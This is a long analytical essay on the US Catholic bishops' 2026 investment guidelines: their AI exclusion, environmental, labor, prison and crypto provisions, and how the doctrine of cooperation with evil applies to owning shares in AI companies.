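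In the USCCB's *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025), the bishops asked Congress for a regulatory framework based on ethical principles. Digital Watch's *AI must protect dignity, say US bishops* lists more specific requests, including greater transparency, rules for autonomous weapons and stronger protections for children and workers. These requests closely follow the bishops' moral argument, since autonomous weapons remove a human decision and transparency makes it possible to find out who is responsible for one. In a later Labor Day statement, the USCCB again called for a sound legal framework. The USCCB's web page *Artificial Intelligence* traces the letter and the statement to Catholic social teaching and *Antiqua et Nova*.

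The ten headings of the USCCB's 2026 *10 Essential Steps for Keeping Artificial Intelligence at the Service of Humanity* are a shorter version of the same program. The first concerns the dignity of all human life, the ninth is to direct innovation toward the common good, and the tenth calls for international cooperation rooted in solidarity. These three state the standards for judging a company's answers, so they are harder to turn into questions than the other seven, which cover matters such as privacy and work. International cooperation is also mostly a matter for governments.

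The newest effort is Cantú's Task Force on Preserving Human Dignity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. Cantú, who leads the diocese of San Jose in Silicon Valley, named *Magnifica Humanitas* as the group's guide. He compared AI with the industrial revolution, to which Leo XIII responded in *Rerum Novarum*. The comparison helps explain the task force's interest in workers, since *Rerum Novarum* defended just wages and the right to form workers' associations.

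At the assembly that approved the guidelines, Cantú said the task force would help lobby lawmakers for "clear guardrails on the development and use of AI". It will also monitor AI's effects on jobs and speak up for workers. The task force plans to offer training for bishops and work with Catholic universities on AI education, according to Catholic World Report. The Associated Press reports that the bishops are particularly concerned about young people and that the task force hopes to become a clearinghouse for good practice and AI literacy. Camosy is one of its three academic consultants.

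This work could also help the USCCB as an investor. A task force that follows layoffs and meets technology executives will learn things the USCCB needs to know about a company before excluding it or asking it to change. But the task force's announced plans are for education and public policy, so the USCCB would have to make sure that knowledge reaches the people who manage its money.

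## Environment, labor, detention and new financial products

The 2026 AI exclusion covers companies that design, develop or manufacture AI. The other sections of the guidelines apply to any company whose shares the USCCB might buy, so a company can satisfy the AI section and still fail another. For example, CoreCivic runs prisons and does not develop AI, so the AI exclusion does not affect it, but the new rule on private prisons does.

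Catholic Culture lists new provisions on AI, emerging financial risks, private prisons and immigrant detention, but none on the environment. Fraga's headline, however, includes the environment among the subjects the guidelines consider. The most likely explanation is that the bishops kept their 2021 environmental policies, perhaps with new wording, since those policies were already extensive.

| Subject | 2021 text | Reported change in 2026 |
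|---|---|---|
| Climate, water, biodiversity | Policies under the environmental heading, including V.1 and V.2 on emissions and V.5 and V.6 on water | No specific change reported |
| Wages, unions, worker safety | Policies under economic justice | Encouragement for companies to support workers who lose jobs to automation |
| Private prisons, immigrant detention | No separate policy | No investment in companies that build or administer them |
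| Cryptocurrency, prediction markets | No separate policy | Both added as subjects |

### Climate, water and biodiversity

Under its 2021 approach to climate, the USCCB first pressed companies to adopt policies in line with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty that aims to keep global warming well below two degrees Celsius. It would consider divesting from those that consistently failed to do so. An oil company could therefore stay in the portfolio, at least for a time.

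Judging companies by their policies is easier than judging them by their results, but it can be too generous. Google set a goal of net-zero emissions by 2030, but its emissions rose by 48 percent between 2019 and 2023, largely because of its data centers and supply chain. An investor who checks only whether Google has a climate policy would be satisfied despite this increase.

Biodiversity is harder to assess than climate because it has no common unit like the ton of carbon dioxide. A company can report its worldwide emissions as one number, but the damage from draining a wetland depends on which species live there. An investor has to ask about particular sites, and few fund managers have the staff to do that.

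Two months before the vote, the USCCB published "*Magnifica Humanitas* and Integral Ecology," a two-page resource that connects the environment with AI. According to Catholic Culture's *New USCCB resource discusses AI data centers*, it has sections on hyperscale data centers (the very large sites that cloud companies and AI developers use), environmental impacts, the human impact of AI development, the effects on communities, and where people can find hope. The resource is separate from the investment guidelines and does not create a rule for investors, but its headings suggest that the bishops' concerns about data centers go beyond carbon.

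### A data center operator

A publicly traded company might own a large data center and lease space in it to AI developers. The environmental policies would apply to this company, but the AI exclusion would not, because the company trains no models and makes no chips.

Suppose also that the site draws 100 megawatts around the clock, which is a lot but well below what the biggest AI sites draw. Over a year it would use 876,000 megawatt-hours, about as much as 80,000 American homes. If gas-fired power plants supplied all of it, emitting roughly 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the site would cause about 350,000 tons of emissions. With hydroelectric power, emissions would be close to zero.

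Under V.1 and V.2 of the 2021 text, an investor would therefore look at the source of the electricity as well as the amount. The company's report may not show the source, because accounting rules let a company that pays for wind power elsewhere on the grid count its electricity as clean, even if a gas plant supplies the site on still nights. The wind contract may have value, especially if it pays for a new wind farm, but it does not shut down the gas plant. An investor needs two emissions figures, one that counts such contracts and one based on the local grid.

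The operator chose the location, the cooling system and usually the power supply, and these are the decisions its shareholders can hope to change. Its tenants use the electricity and decide how hard to run their computers, so the operator could argue that they should answer for that use.

Google's data centers in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, used about 355 million gallons of water in 2021, according to city records. That was nearly a million gallons a day and more than a quarter of the city's total water use. The same volume would hardly be noticeable in Chicago, which draws on Lake Michigan. An investor who applies V.5 and V.6 of the 2021 text should therefore compare a site's water use with the local supply and ask what happens in a drought.

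The emissions and water policies can conflict. Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water, which saves electricity. An operator can switch to a closed system that recirculates its water, but the chillers usually need more power. If they raised the electricity use of the 100-megawatt site by a tenth, and the extra power came from gas, emissions would rise by about 35,000 tons a year. The operator should probably save water in a desert with plenty of solar power, and save electricity in a rainy region that burns coal.

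None of the accounts of the November vote describes a change to these four policies. If they carried over, the USCCB would press an operator with a poor record to change rather than automatically exclude it. On climate, it would consider selling its shares if the company persistently refused. This is milder than what an AI developer faces under the dignity exclusion, even though damage such as a dry reservoir may be easier to prove than harm to dignity.

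### When environmental aims conflict with AI's benefits

In their June 2025 letter to Congress, as Catholic News Agency reported, the bishops wrote that AI can help in "finding solutions to the current crises of energy and the environment", but they also expressed concern about the energy and resources it consumes and about electronic waste containing mercury and lead. This waste is easy to overlook because it appears years later, when operators replace their chips, and often far from the data center.

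Supporters of new data centers can point to uses that directly benefit the environment. AI models forecast the weather, help grid operators balance wind and solar power, and search for better battery materials. Large technology companies can also pay for new clean power. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania so that its owner could restart it. If a town rejects a data center, the developer may also build it somewhere with a dirtier grid.

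Opponents reply that the harms are immediate and local, while the benefits are uncertain and go mostly to other people. A family near the site may pay more for electricity and water without ever using the models that run there. The same computers might be used both to search for battery materials and to write advertisements, so an operator overstates its case if it cites the battery research to justify all its electricity use. More efficient chips do not necessarily reduce total electricity consumption, since cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it.

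Most of this environmental damage depends on where and how a company builds its data centers, and a battery researcher who uses AI gets the same answer whether the data center is in a wet region or a desert. This favors engaging with companies over excluding them from a portfolio. The argument is weaker when demand grows so fast that every available site has a dirty grid or scarce water, because someone then has to decide which uses of AI are worth the damage. The environmental policies cover companies rather than particular uses of AI, so they give an investor little help with that decision.

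### Wages, unions and workers replaced by AI

The 2021 labor policies mainly cover fair wages, the right to join a union and safe workplaces, and the USCCB pursues them mostly as a shareholder. They apply to parts of an AI company's operations that investors may overlook. A developer can pay its engineers very well and still rely on contractors abroad who earn a few dollars an hour labeling violent or sexual material. Their work makes the model safer, which would help the company under the AI section, but their pay and the work's effect on their mental health would count against it under the labor policies.

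An insurer with 10,000 call-center employees could introduce an AI system and dismiss 4,000 of them. If the remaining 6,000 have good wages, a union contract and safe offices, the insurer still does well on the three main subjects of the 2021 policies. Its record might even improve, because it can afford to pay a smaller staff more.

Some investors read the 2021 text more broadly. The proxy adviser Egan-Jones bases its Catholic voting policy on the USCCB's guidelines, though the policy predates the November revision. *Faith-Based* (2026) lists job security among the issues the policy addresses, along with wage levels, workplace safety and local economic development. The policy generally supports shareholder proposals that promote social responsibility, so a client of Egan-Jones might vote for a proposal that asks the insurer to explain the dismissals. But job security is one of several considerations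 in the policy, and the proposal would ask only for an explanation, which would not protect anyone's job.

The 2026 provision on supporting workers who lose their jobs to automation addresses the insurer's case more directly. It concerns what a company owes workers after dismissing them. Support could mean retraining, severance pay, help finding another job or a different post in the same company. Federal law already requires most large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so a company that offers only notice is just meeting its legal obligation.

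The reported provision does not address whether the insurer should have dismissed the 4,000. *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II's 1981 encyclical on work, calls unemployment an evil in all cases and holds that labor takes priority over capital, so an investor could infer that a company should try to keep people before it replaces them. The insurer might reply that its competitors are also automating, and that falling behind would put all 10,000 jobs at risk. This is sometimes true, but it is more convincing from a company that is losing money than from one that uses the savings to buy back its own shares.

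Suppose instead that the insurer dismisses nobody but stops hiring, and 4,000 people retire or leave over six years. The town loses just as many jobs, and the people most affected are the young workers the insurer would have hired. The company has no displaced workers to support, so it could meet the new provision in full.

Job losses would also make a poor basis for a screen. A company can blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, because automation sounds better to shareholders than falling sales. It can also describe real automation as a reorganization. A limit on job losses would penalize the insurer that cuts jobs but not the company that sold it the AI system, which may be hiring. Engagement would work better, since shareholders can ask a company how many jobs it expects to eliminate and what it is doing for the people in them.

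### Private prisons and immigrant detention

The rule on prisons is much firmer. According to Hale, the USCCB will not own shares in any company that "build[s] or administer[s]" private prisons or detention centers, including immigration facilities. The 2021 text had no separate policy on prisons or detention centers. On the day of the vote, InfoVaticana described private prisons as an area that deserves a Catholic investor's attention, which made the provision seem weaker than an exclusion.

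Hertzler-McCain's headline, that the bishops voted "to divest from private prisons", accurately describes what the rule requires. Because keeping shares is still investing, the rule is most naturally read as requiring the USCCB to sell any shares it owns in private prison companies and buy no more. Hale does not name any prison company in which the USCCB owned shares. As Hale gives it, the rule does not require the USCCB to engage with these companies first.

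CBIS (2026), a Catholic investor, announced on 2 July that it had divested from CoreCivic and GEO Group, the two best-known private prison companies in the United States, after six years of pressing them on human rights and restorative justice. It cited the companies' business model and problems of oversight. Two groups of its funds had held the shares, so Catholic institutions that invested in those funds had been part owners of both companies, perhaps without knowing it.

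The business model is the stronger argument for excluding detention companies. A clothing company can stop using sweatshops and still sell clothes, but a company that earns its income from detaining people has a financial interest in more detention, whatever its managers intend. A shareholder might persuade it to improve medical care in its facilities, which would matter a great deal to the people inside, but the company would still profit from detaining more people.

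Federal policy gave that argument more urgency in 2026. In February, Bishop Brendan Cahill, chairman of the USCCB's Committee on Migration, responded to a government plan for eight detention "mega-centers" that could each hold 7,000 to 10,000 people, or 56,000 to 80,000 in all. He called the plans deeply troubling and said the private prison industry stood to gain the most from expanding immigration detention. After that statement, the conference could hardly have justified investing in the industry.

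The USCCB and CBIS exclude slightly different companies. CBIS excludes those whose primary business is owning, operating or managing private detention centers. The USCCB's rule covers companies that "build or administer" them, which includes construction companies, and Hale mentions no requirement that detention be the company's main business. Read strictly, the rule would exclude a large builder that puts up one private detention center among hundreds of schools and hospitals, while CBIS could keep the shares. A landlord that leases a warehouse to a detention company neither builds nor administers the center, but CBIS might exclude it as an owner if such leases were its main business.

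The rule's wording does not cover a caterer or telephone company that serves detention centers, or a company whose software helps immigration agents find the people they detain. An investor who wants to exclude any of these companies needs another policy or an argument from the doctrine of cooperation with evil.

### Cryptocurrency and prediction markets

Catholic Culture's phrase "emerging financial risks" probably refers to the additions on cryptocurrency and prediction markets that Christian reports. If so, the bishops may be worried about losing the conference's money as well as about wrongdoing. In the 2021 text's terms, the additions would concern financial as well as ethical stewardship.

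Cryptocurrency is a financially risky investment. A company's shares give their owner a claim on its profits, but a bitcoin produces no income, so an investor gains only if someone later pays more for it. Prices have repeatedly fallen by more than half, and a diocese that needs the money for priests' pensions cannot wait years for a recovery that might not come. Defenders of cryptocurrency answer that it helps people whose national currency is collapsing and people who would otherwise pay high fees to send money home to relatives. These are good reasons for those people to use it, but they do not make it a suitable investment for a pension fund.

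Prediction markets raise the moral question more directly, because their customers are betting. According to the Catechism, games of chance and wagers are not in themselves unjust, but they become unacceptable when they deprive people of what they need to provide for themselves and others. Supporters of prediction markets argue that the prices are useful forecasts, since people with good information have a reason to bet. But a market on whether a war will begin lets people profit from the war, and may tempt an official who knows the date to bet on it. In 2018 the Vatican criticized some financial contracts as a form of gambling on the failure of others, and the same objection could be made to a bet on a famine or a bankruptcy.

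The effect of these provisions on a portfolio depends on whether they cover only the products or also the companies that deal in them. A Catholic institution can easily avoid buying bitcoin, but avoiding Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, is harder because the company joined the S&P 500 in May 2025 and every fund that tracks the index bought its shares. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, agreed in October 2025 to invest up to two billion dollars in the prediction market Polymarket. A screen that lets companies earn up to 10 percent of their revenue from these products would exclude Coinbase but almost certainly keep Intercontinental Exchange, whose income comes mainly from its exchanges and its data and mortgage businesses.

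Both the new financial provisions and the older environmental ones are relevant to companies that mine bitcoin. These companies run warehouses full of computers that compete to add transactions to bitcoin's shared record, and they can use as much electricity as a large data center. Several have begun leasing their sites to AI companies, which pay more reliably. A miner that switched entirely to leasing would no longer be involved in cryptocurrency, but it could still draw the same power from the same grid, and an investor would still have to judge it under V.1 and V.2.

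## When it is wrong to own shares in a company

The prison rule does not cover a caterer that cooks for a detention center, but a Catholic investor may still wonder whether to own the caterer's shares. Catholic moral theologians judge such cases by the doctrine of cooperation with evil. They recognize that almost everyone contributes to other people's wrongdoing in some way, as when taxpayers fund an unjust war or a hardware store sells a crowbar to a burglar. The doctrine separates contributions that are always wrong from those that a good enough reason can justify.

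### Formal and material cooperation

Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian bishop who wrote an influential manual of moral theology, based the main distinction on intention. Someone who shares the wrongdoer's intention cooperates formally, which is always wrong, while someone who contributes to the act without wanting it cooperates materially, which is sometimes permissible. For example, a man who drives robbers to a bank for a share of the money cooperates formally, but if they make him drive at gunpoint, he cooperates only materially.

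In *Evangelium Vitae*, his 1995 encyclical on human life, John Paul II wrote that some acts are formal cooperation by their very nature, because they amount to direct participation in the wrong. People who commit such acts cannot excuse themselves by pointing to their motives. A willing getaway driver, for example, shares the blame for a robbery even if he says he cares only about his fee.

Most investors also care mainly about the money, but their position is usually different, because someone who buys shares in a drug company for the dividend need not want everything the company does. This defense is weaker when the company has only one business. A company that makes only pornography earns its profits by selling it, so an investor can hardly hope for the profits without hoping for the sales.

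Theologians divide material cooperation further by how the contribution relates to the wrongful act. Immediate cooperation means taking part in the act itself, as when a nurse assists the surgeon during an abortion. Mediate cooperation means making the act possible or easier without taking part in it, as when a cleaner prepares the operating room. Mediate cooperation is proximate when the contribution is close to the act and remote when it is far away, so cleaning the operating room is more proximate than supplying the hospital's electricity. The USCCB's 2009 directives for Catholic hospitals prohibit immediate material cooperation in abortion, euthanasia and other acts that the Church considers wrong in themselves.

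Mediate material cooperation is permissible with a proportionate reason, but fear or inconvenience may not be enough. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the opinion that a servant acting out of fear of serious harm commits no grave sin by holding the ladder while his master climbs through a window to rape a woman. The graver the wrong and the closer the contribution, the stronger the reason has to be. It also matters whether the wrongdoer could manage without the help, and whether the cooperator could obtain the same good another way.

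The Vatican's doctrinal office applied these principles to COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020. Some manufacturers had used cell lines that scientists derived decades earlier from aborted fetuses. The office judged that people who took the vaccines cooperated only remotely in those abortions, and that the danger of the pandemic justified taking them when no other vaccine was available.

Investors normally own shares for the return. That can be a serious reason when the money supports retired priests or a soup kitchen, but it has limits. Grabowski is a moral theologian who advises the Knights of Columbus's investment firm. In *Investing in the Light of Faith* (2023), he calls money a gift of creation that can become an idol and divert people from God.

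Whether an investor can replace a stock often matters more than how much it returns. A fund with shares in 500 companies can usually replace a small company with another that has similar prospects. It then gives up almost nothing by selling, so even a remote connection to a grave wrong is hard to justify. Microsoft and Nvidia are much harder to replace because they make up a large part of the American stock market. Under the doctrine, it is therefore easier to justify owning shares in the companies that are hardest to avoid, including several of the most important AI companies.

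How closely a shareholder cooperates in a company's wrongdoing depends on the kind of ownership. An investor who buys newly issued shares gives the company money to spend, while one who buys existing shares pays the previous owner. A founder with a majority of the votes can stop a wrongful activity, unlike a parish with fifty shares. The distinction is necessary because shareholders can include both the person who ordered the wrong and people who have never heard of it. The book on faithful investing by the Gibbons Institute (2024), at The Catholic University of America, has separate parts on levels of ownership and on large shareholders and direct management.

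### Scandal

The Catechism defines scandal as an attitude or behavior that leads another person to do evil, rather than a public embarrassment, as in everyday English. It adds that scandal is more serious when the person who gives it has authority or when those led astray are weak. A bishop is therefore more likely to give grave scandal than a private investor with the same portfolio.

Suppose a diocese has $20,000 in a company that sells sexualized companion chatbots, which simulate a romantic or sexual partner. The diocese bought the shares on the stock market from another investor, owns a tiny fraction of the company and uses the dividends to help run a school. If cooperation were the only concern, the diocese's treasurer might argue that the connection is remote and that supporting the school is a good enough reason to keep the shares. But the school warns its students against these chatbots.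 A student who learns about the investment may conclude that the warning is insincere, or that the chatbots can't be so bad if the bishop makes money from them. If that student then starts using one, the diocese has helped lead him to it, even though its $20,000 did nothing for the company.

The directives for Catholic hospitals apply the same reasoning to partnerships with other hospitals. Under the 2009 edition, a Catholic hospital may have to refuse an arrangement because of the scandal it might cause, even if the arrangement is otherwise acceptable as cooperation. The directives add that the hospital can sometimes prevent scandal by explaining what it is doing. An investor who keeps a share to press for reform can likewise publish its reason and its requests. The diocese in the example would find this difficult because the company sells little besides the product the diocese objects to.

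Not every complaint is evidence of scandal. Theologians have long distinguished people who are really led astray from those who take offense out of malice, and an investor doesn't have to sell shares whenever someone criticizes the company. Bad publicity is a financial and political problem, and it becomes scandal in the moral sense only if it encourages wrongdoing.

Keeping investments secret is a poor way to avoid scandal, even though scandal depends on what other people know. Holdings tend to become public eventually, through a fund's own reports or a journalist's inquiries, and a diocese that has concealed them will have more trouble convincing people that it had a good reason to hold them.

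### How the guidelines turn the doctrine into limits

A fund manager with thousands of companies to check cannot consult a theologian about each one, so the guidelines replace much of the judgment with limits that a manager can apply to a company's accounts or business description. The 2021 text has several such limits, and the table applies them to an invented retailer with annual revenue of $10 billion. The retailer sells $1.2 billion of tobacco and $800 million of contraceptives, and owns a small engineering firm that earns $20 million from parts for nuclear warheads.

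| Activity | Limit in the 2021 text | The retailer's revenue from it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Any revenue | 0.2 percent | Excluded |
| Pornography | Sole purpose of the company | None | Allowed |
| Gambling | Primary purpose of the company | None | Allowed |
| Tobacco | Primary purpose of the company | 12 percent | Allowed |
| Sale of contraceptives | 10 percent of revenue | 8 percent | Allowed |

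The USCCB would have to refuse the retailer's shares because of its smallest business, the engineering firm. If the retailer sold that firm, it would meet every limit in the table, although it would still earn $2 billion a year from tobacco and contraceptives. If the USCCB applied the 10 percent limit to tobacco, the retailer would fail that limit too.

The doctrine explains some of these differences. The Second Vatican Council condemned the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities as a crime against God and humanity, and a company that helps prepare for such destruction is not excused by its ordinary business, however large. A limit based on purpose identifies companies whose owners can hardly want the profits without wanting the activity. The 10 percent limit allows investment in shops that sell an objectionable product among thousands of others, where the shareholder's cooperation is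 more remote. But the doctrine gives no reason to choose 10 percent rather than 5 or 15. The number is a practical compromise, and a reasonable one if investors remember that a company at 9 percent is not morally very different from one at 11.

The sole-purpose limit for pornography is weak if an investor reads it literally. A studio that earned 95 percent of its revenue from pornography and the rest from wedding videos would have two purposes, so the limit would not exclude it. The bishops almost certainly did not intend this, so a sensible manager would treat the wedding videos as a sideline and exclude the studio.

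Percentage limits also favor large companies. A drugstore chain with $50 million in revenue, 12 percent of it from contraceptives, sells $6 million worth and fails the 10 percent limit. A retailer with $200 billion in revenue, 2 percent of it from contraceptives, sells $4 billion worth and passes. If the retailer bought the chain, the combined company would pass too. A revenue limit measures how much a company depends on an activity, which is relevant to the company's purpose, but not how much harm the company does or how much an investor contributes to it. The result is the same for a parish with fifty shares as for a founder with a majority.

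Shareholders can still put pressure on a company that meets the investment restrictions. CBIS's summary of the 2021 policies lists these restrictions and the policies on active ownership in separate columns. In some cases, an investor may also tolerate a small holding to have a shareholder vote.

No published account of the November 2026 vote reports a change to these revenue limits. InfoVaticana reports that the revision keeps the strategy of avoiding harm, which includes the limits, and Catholic Culture does not mention them in its list of new provisions. Most of the limits therefore probably carried over, but journalists could easily overlook a change from 10 percent to 5. A manager should check the final text before applying any figure from 2021.

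Press accounts of the new AI exclusion do not mention a percentage either. If the exclusion has no revenue limit, it could rule out a company because of a very small part of its business.

### Applying the doctrine to AI companies

A revenue limit is almost useless for general-purpose AI. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot might use it to write both a job application and a fraudulent email. The developer receives the same $20 however the chatbot is used, so no accountant could say how much of it came from fraud. Public companies in the United States report revenue by business segment. Alphabet's main segments are Google Services and Google Cloud, so investors can see how much it earns from cloud computing, but not how much it earns from customers who use its models to deceive people.

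The doctrine is more helpful because it does not depend on revenue. The person who sends the fraudulent email is the wrongdoer, and a developer that doesn't want the fraud cooperates only materially. Its proportionate reason is the value of the model's good uses, and this reason is much stronger if the developer has tried to prevent the bad ones. A developer that could block most fraudulent requests at little expense, without making the model worse for anyone else, cannot justify the fraud by pointing to the job applications, because it could have helped with those without assisting the fraud. Shareholders should therefore ask what safeguards the developer has and how well they work.

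A developer may also intend a use that the Church considers wrong. For example, a company might add an erotic mode to its chatbot and earn 3 percent of its revenue from that mode. The company built and advertises the mode, so it cannot blame the users. The 2021 limit on pornography would not exclude the company, since erotica is not its sole purpose. The 2026 exclusion might apply, even at 3 percent of revenue, if the USCCB judged that the mode failed to safeguard dignity.

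Whether it is wrong to own shares in a company depends heavily on the company's role, as three hypothetical companies illustrate. The first sells only sexualized companion chatbots. It rents computers from the second, a cloud provider, which bought its chips from the third, a chipmaker.

In the Church's judgment, the companion company itself does wrong. The Catechism calls pornography a grave offense that injures the dignity of everyone involved. Its definition refers to displaying the intimate acts of real partners to others, which does not quite fit a conversation with a machine. The new test of dignity avoids this difficulty because it concerns whether the technology safeguards the person who uses it, and a product that keeps lonely people paying for simulated affection would have trouble passing. A venture capital fund that buys new shares in the company pays for the next version of the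 product, which is fairly proximate cooperation. It is hard to think of a proportionate reason for this, because the company has no other business that could justify the investment.

The cloud provider cooperates materially, and how closely depends on what it knows and can control. It has a contract with the companion company, sets rules for how customers may use its computers and can close an account. Cloud providers can also act on a particular use once they learn of it. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. A provider that knows about a serious wrong needs a better reason to keep renting out the computers than one that doesn't know. The rest of the provider's business is a good reason for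 a shareholder to keep the shares, and the rules for customers are an obvious subject for a letter to the company.

The chipmaker is one step further removed. It may have sold the chips to a server manufacturer years before the companion company existed, and a cancer researcher could use the same chips the next day. The chipmaker's cooperation is remote, and its shareholders' cooperation is even more remote. In most cases the doctrine would allow a Catholic investor to own the shares.

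The number of steps matters, but theologians also treat cooperation as more serious when the wrongdoer could not easily do without it. A customer refused by one crowbar maker can buy from another, but very few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so a chipmaker's refusal to sell could stop a project. Knowing how its chips will be used can also bring a chipmaker closer to the wrongdoing. If a government's surveillance agency orders 10,000 chips directly, and the chipmaker sends engineers to adapt them to the agency's software, the chipmaker is no longer a distant supplier. The 2026 exclusion might apply to such a company anyway, because it covers the manufacture of AI, which could be read to include making the chips.

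### Whether a small shareholder contributes anything

Many economists and some philosophers doubt that a small investor cooperates with a company at all. Suppose a diocese owns $1 million worth of shares in an AI company worth $2 trillion, or one two-millionth of it. The argument that the diocese has no part in the company's wrongdoing runs as follows:

1. The diocese bought its shares in a secondary market, which means that the money went to another investor and none of it to the company.
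2. A purchase that small has no noticeable effect on the share price, so it does not make it easier for the company to raise money.
3. If the diocese sold, someone else would own the shares and the company would behave exactly as before.
4. People are responsible for another's wrongdoing only if they contribute to it.

The first step is correct for nearly all shares that Catholic institutions buy. The second and third are close to correct for a single small investor, but less so for many investors acting together. Whether larger-scale divestment affects companies is an empirical question. Philosophers disagree mainly about the fourth step.

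Derek Parfit argued against a similar assumption in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by imagining a thousand torturers. Each presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small for any victim to notice, but together the torturers cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The comparison with shareholders is imperfect because the torturers' buttons do cause the pain, while trades in existing shares may contribute nothing to harm, even together, if other investors are always ready to buy at the same price.

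Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part made no difference. His example is the Allied bombing of Dresden. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had not flown, yet it would be strange to say that no crew had anything to do with the fire. On this view, an investor who deliberately buys into a company and shares in its gains might be accountable for its acts, however small the stake.

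It is unclear whether a shareholder takes part in a company's wrongdoing in the relevant sense. A bomber crew intends to help destroy the city, whereas a diocese with an index fund intends to pay its pensions and may not know which companies it owns. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin stay closer to the older theology, arguing that complicity requires a contribution that helps, or at least could help, the wrongdoer. They treat condoning a wrong as a separate matter, which may be bad in its own way. Their account would clear most small shareholders of complicity, but not those who publicly approve of what the company is doing.

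Ownership itself brings some responsibility. According to the Catechism, people share in others' sins when they fail to hinder them despite an obligation to do so. Shareholders elect the directors, a right outsiders don't have. The parish with fifty shares can't change the result of an election, but it can easily vote through an adviser. A shareholder who never votes is therefore easier to criticize than one who votes against the managers and loses. Investors in a fund have a further excuse because the fund's manager usually casts the votes, though they can choose a manager who votes as they would.

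Profit raises a separate problem. Suppose the AI company in the example makes $100 billion a year in profit, 1 percent of it from a sexualized chatbot. The diocese's share of the profit is $50,000, of which $500 comes from the chatbot. Even if the diocese did nothing to help the company earn that money, it benefits from something it tells its own people is gravely wrong.

Cathleen Kaveny, a theologian and lawyer, named this problem in a 2000 article, *Appropriation of Evil*. A cooperator contributes to someone else's wrongdoing, while an appropriator makes use of its results. The traditional manuals dealt mostly with cooperation, so a person could pass all their tests and still make troubling use of another's wrongdoing. The concept of appropriation fits dividends well because it does not require the shareholder to have caused anything. It also fits the COVID-19 vaccines, whose recipients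 could not have contributed to abortions that took place decades earlier.

An investor who benefits from a wrong does not always have to sell the shares. The philosopher Daniel Butt argued in 2007 that people who benefit from an injustice can owe something to its victims even if they did not commit it. By that reasoning, the diocese could keep the shares and give the $500 to a charity that helps people harmed by such chatbots. This would deal with the money but not the scandal, since a parishioner who reads the list of holdings will see the company's name and probably not the donation. If the company has no other business, the diocese would also be giving away its whole return and would have no financial reason to own the shares.

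Others defend divestment as a form of public witness. When the COP30 climate conference met in Brazil in 2025, 62 faith institutions announced that they were divesting from fossil fuels. Cardinal Augusto Paolo Lojudice of Siena calls the commitment "not only an economic decision, but also a moral one" and describes it as a testimony in *As COP30 meets in Brazil, 62 faith institutions announce fossil fuel divestment*, published by SJES, the Jesuits' social justice and ecology office. A testimony can be worth giving even if the oil companies ignore it. Thomas Hill's 1979 article *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* defends the similar view that people can have good reason to dissociate themselves from a wrong they cannot prevent.

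Steven Cahn, another philosopher, objected in 1987 that an investor can sell shares only if someone else buys them. If it is wrong to own the shares, the seller passes the wrong on to the buyer, much like a person who sells a stolen bicycle because he no longer wants to be involved in theft. A defender can answer that the buyer on a stock exchange was already looking for shares and makes a free choice, so the seller cooperates only remotely. But if the anonymity of the exchange excuses the seller, it also largely excuses the investor who bought the shares in the first place.

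The puzzle weakens the argument from public witness less than it weakens the idea that owning a share is always wrong in itself. A bishop can sell shares without claiming that every owner is guilty. He can say that the Church should not profit from a business it condemns, and that people would misunderstand its teaching if it did. This reason applies more strongly to the USCCB than to a Catholic with an index fund, because few people look to an individual investor for moral teaching or know what that investor owns.

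A sale is a testimony only if people hear about it and understand the reason. If the USCCB announced that it had sold its shares in a maker of sexualized AI companions, most Catholics would understand why. If it sold its shares in a chipmaker because some customers of some cloud providers had misused a model, it would have to explain how the chipmaker was connected to the misuse, and many people would reasonably ask why it had kept its shares in the cloud providers.

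## Pressing AI companies for change as a shareholder

Under the 2021 guidelines, the USCCB could keep shares in a company with a mixed record, such as a cloud provider with some objectionable customers, only if it participated actively as a shareholder and had a "reasonable hope of success" in changing the company. An investor that collected dividends but never voted would fail the first condition, and one that wrote every year to managers who never replied would probably fail the second.

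The phrase doesn't specify what counts as success. A shareholder who asks Microsoft for a report on human rights could be hoping to win a majority vote, to get the report, or to improve the treatment of the people the report concerns. A company can publish the report without changing anything else, or change its conduct even after the shareholder loses the vote.

No published account of the November 2026 vote mentions whether the two conditions survived. Fabre's defense of working for change from within suggests that the strategy of active ownership did. The new text also gives shareholders more to ask of AI companies, since it encourages protecting children online and supporting workers who lose their jobs to automation. But the new AI exclusion limits engagement. Once the USCCB judges that a company's AI fails to safeguard human dignity, it will not invest, even if it has a good chance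 of reforming the company. The USCCB can therefore use active ownership only with AI companies that it has not yet judged or whose faults it considers less serious.

### From a private letter to a public vote

Most engagement takes place in private letters and meetings. A diocese with a few thousand dollars in Alphabet seldom has much influence alone, so religious investors work together. Many belong to the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition whose members have pressed companies for change for more than 50 years. CBIS created and leads ICCR's working group on child safety and technology, which had about 35 member organizations in May 2026. CBIS also takes part in a separate international coalition that questions large technology companies about ethical AI.

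If a company turns down a private request, the investor can file a shareholder resolution. Managers dislike having to print a critical proposal and argue against it in public, so filing one often produces the meeting that a letter did not. In 2021 the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, an order of Catholic sisters, led investors in filing a human rights proposal at Microsoft about the products it licenses to government agencies, including police and immigration authorities. Microsoft agreed that October to commission an independent review, and the investors withdrew the proposal before a vote. Lists of vote results leave out such successes, so they understate the effect of shareholder pressure.

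If the two sides don't reach an agreement, the company prints the proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before they vote at the annual meeting. The board usually adds its reasons for opposing the proposal.

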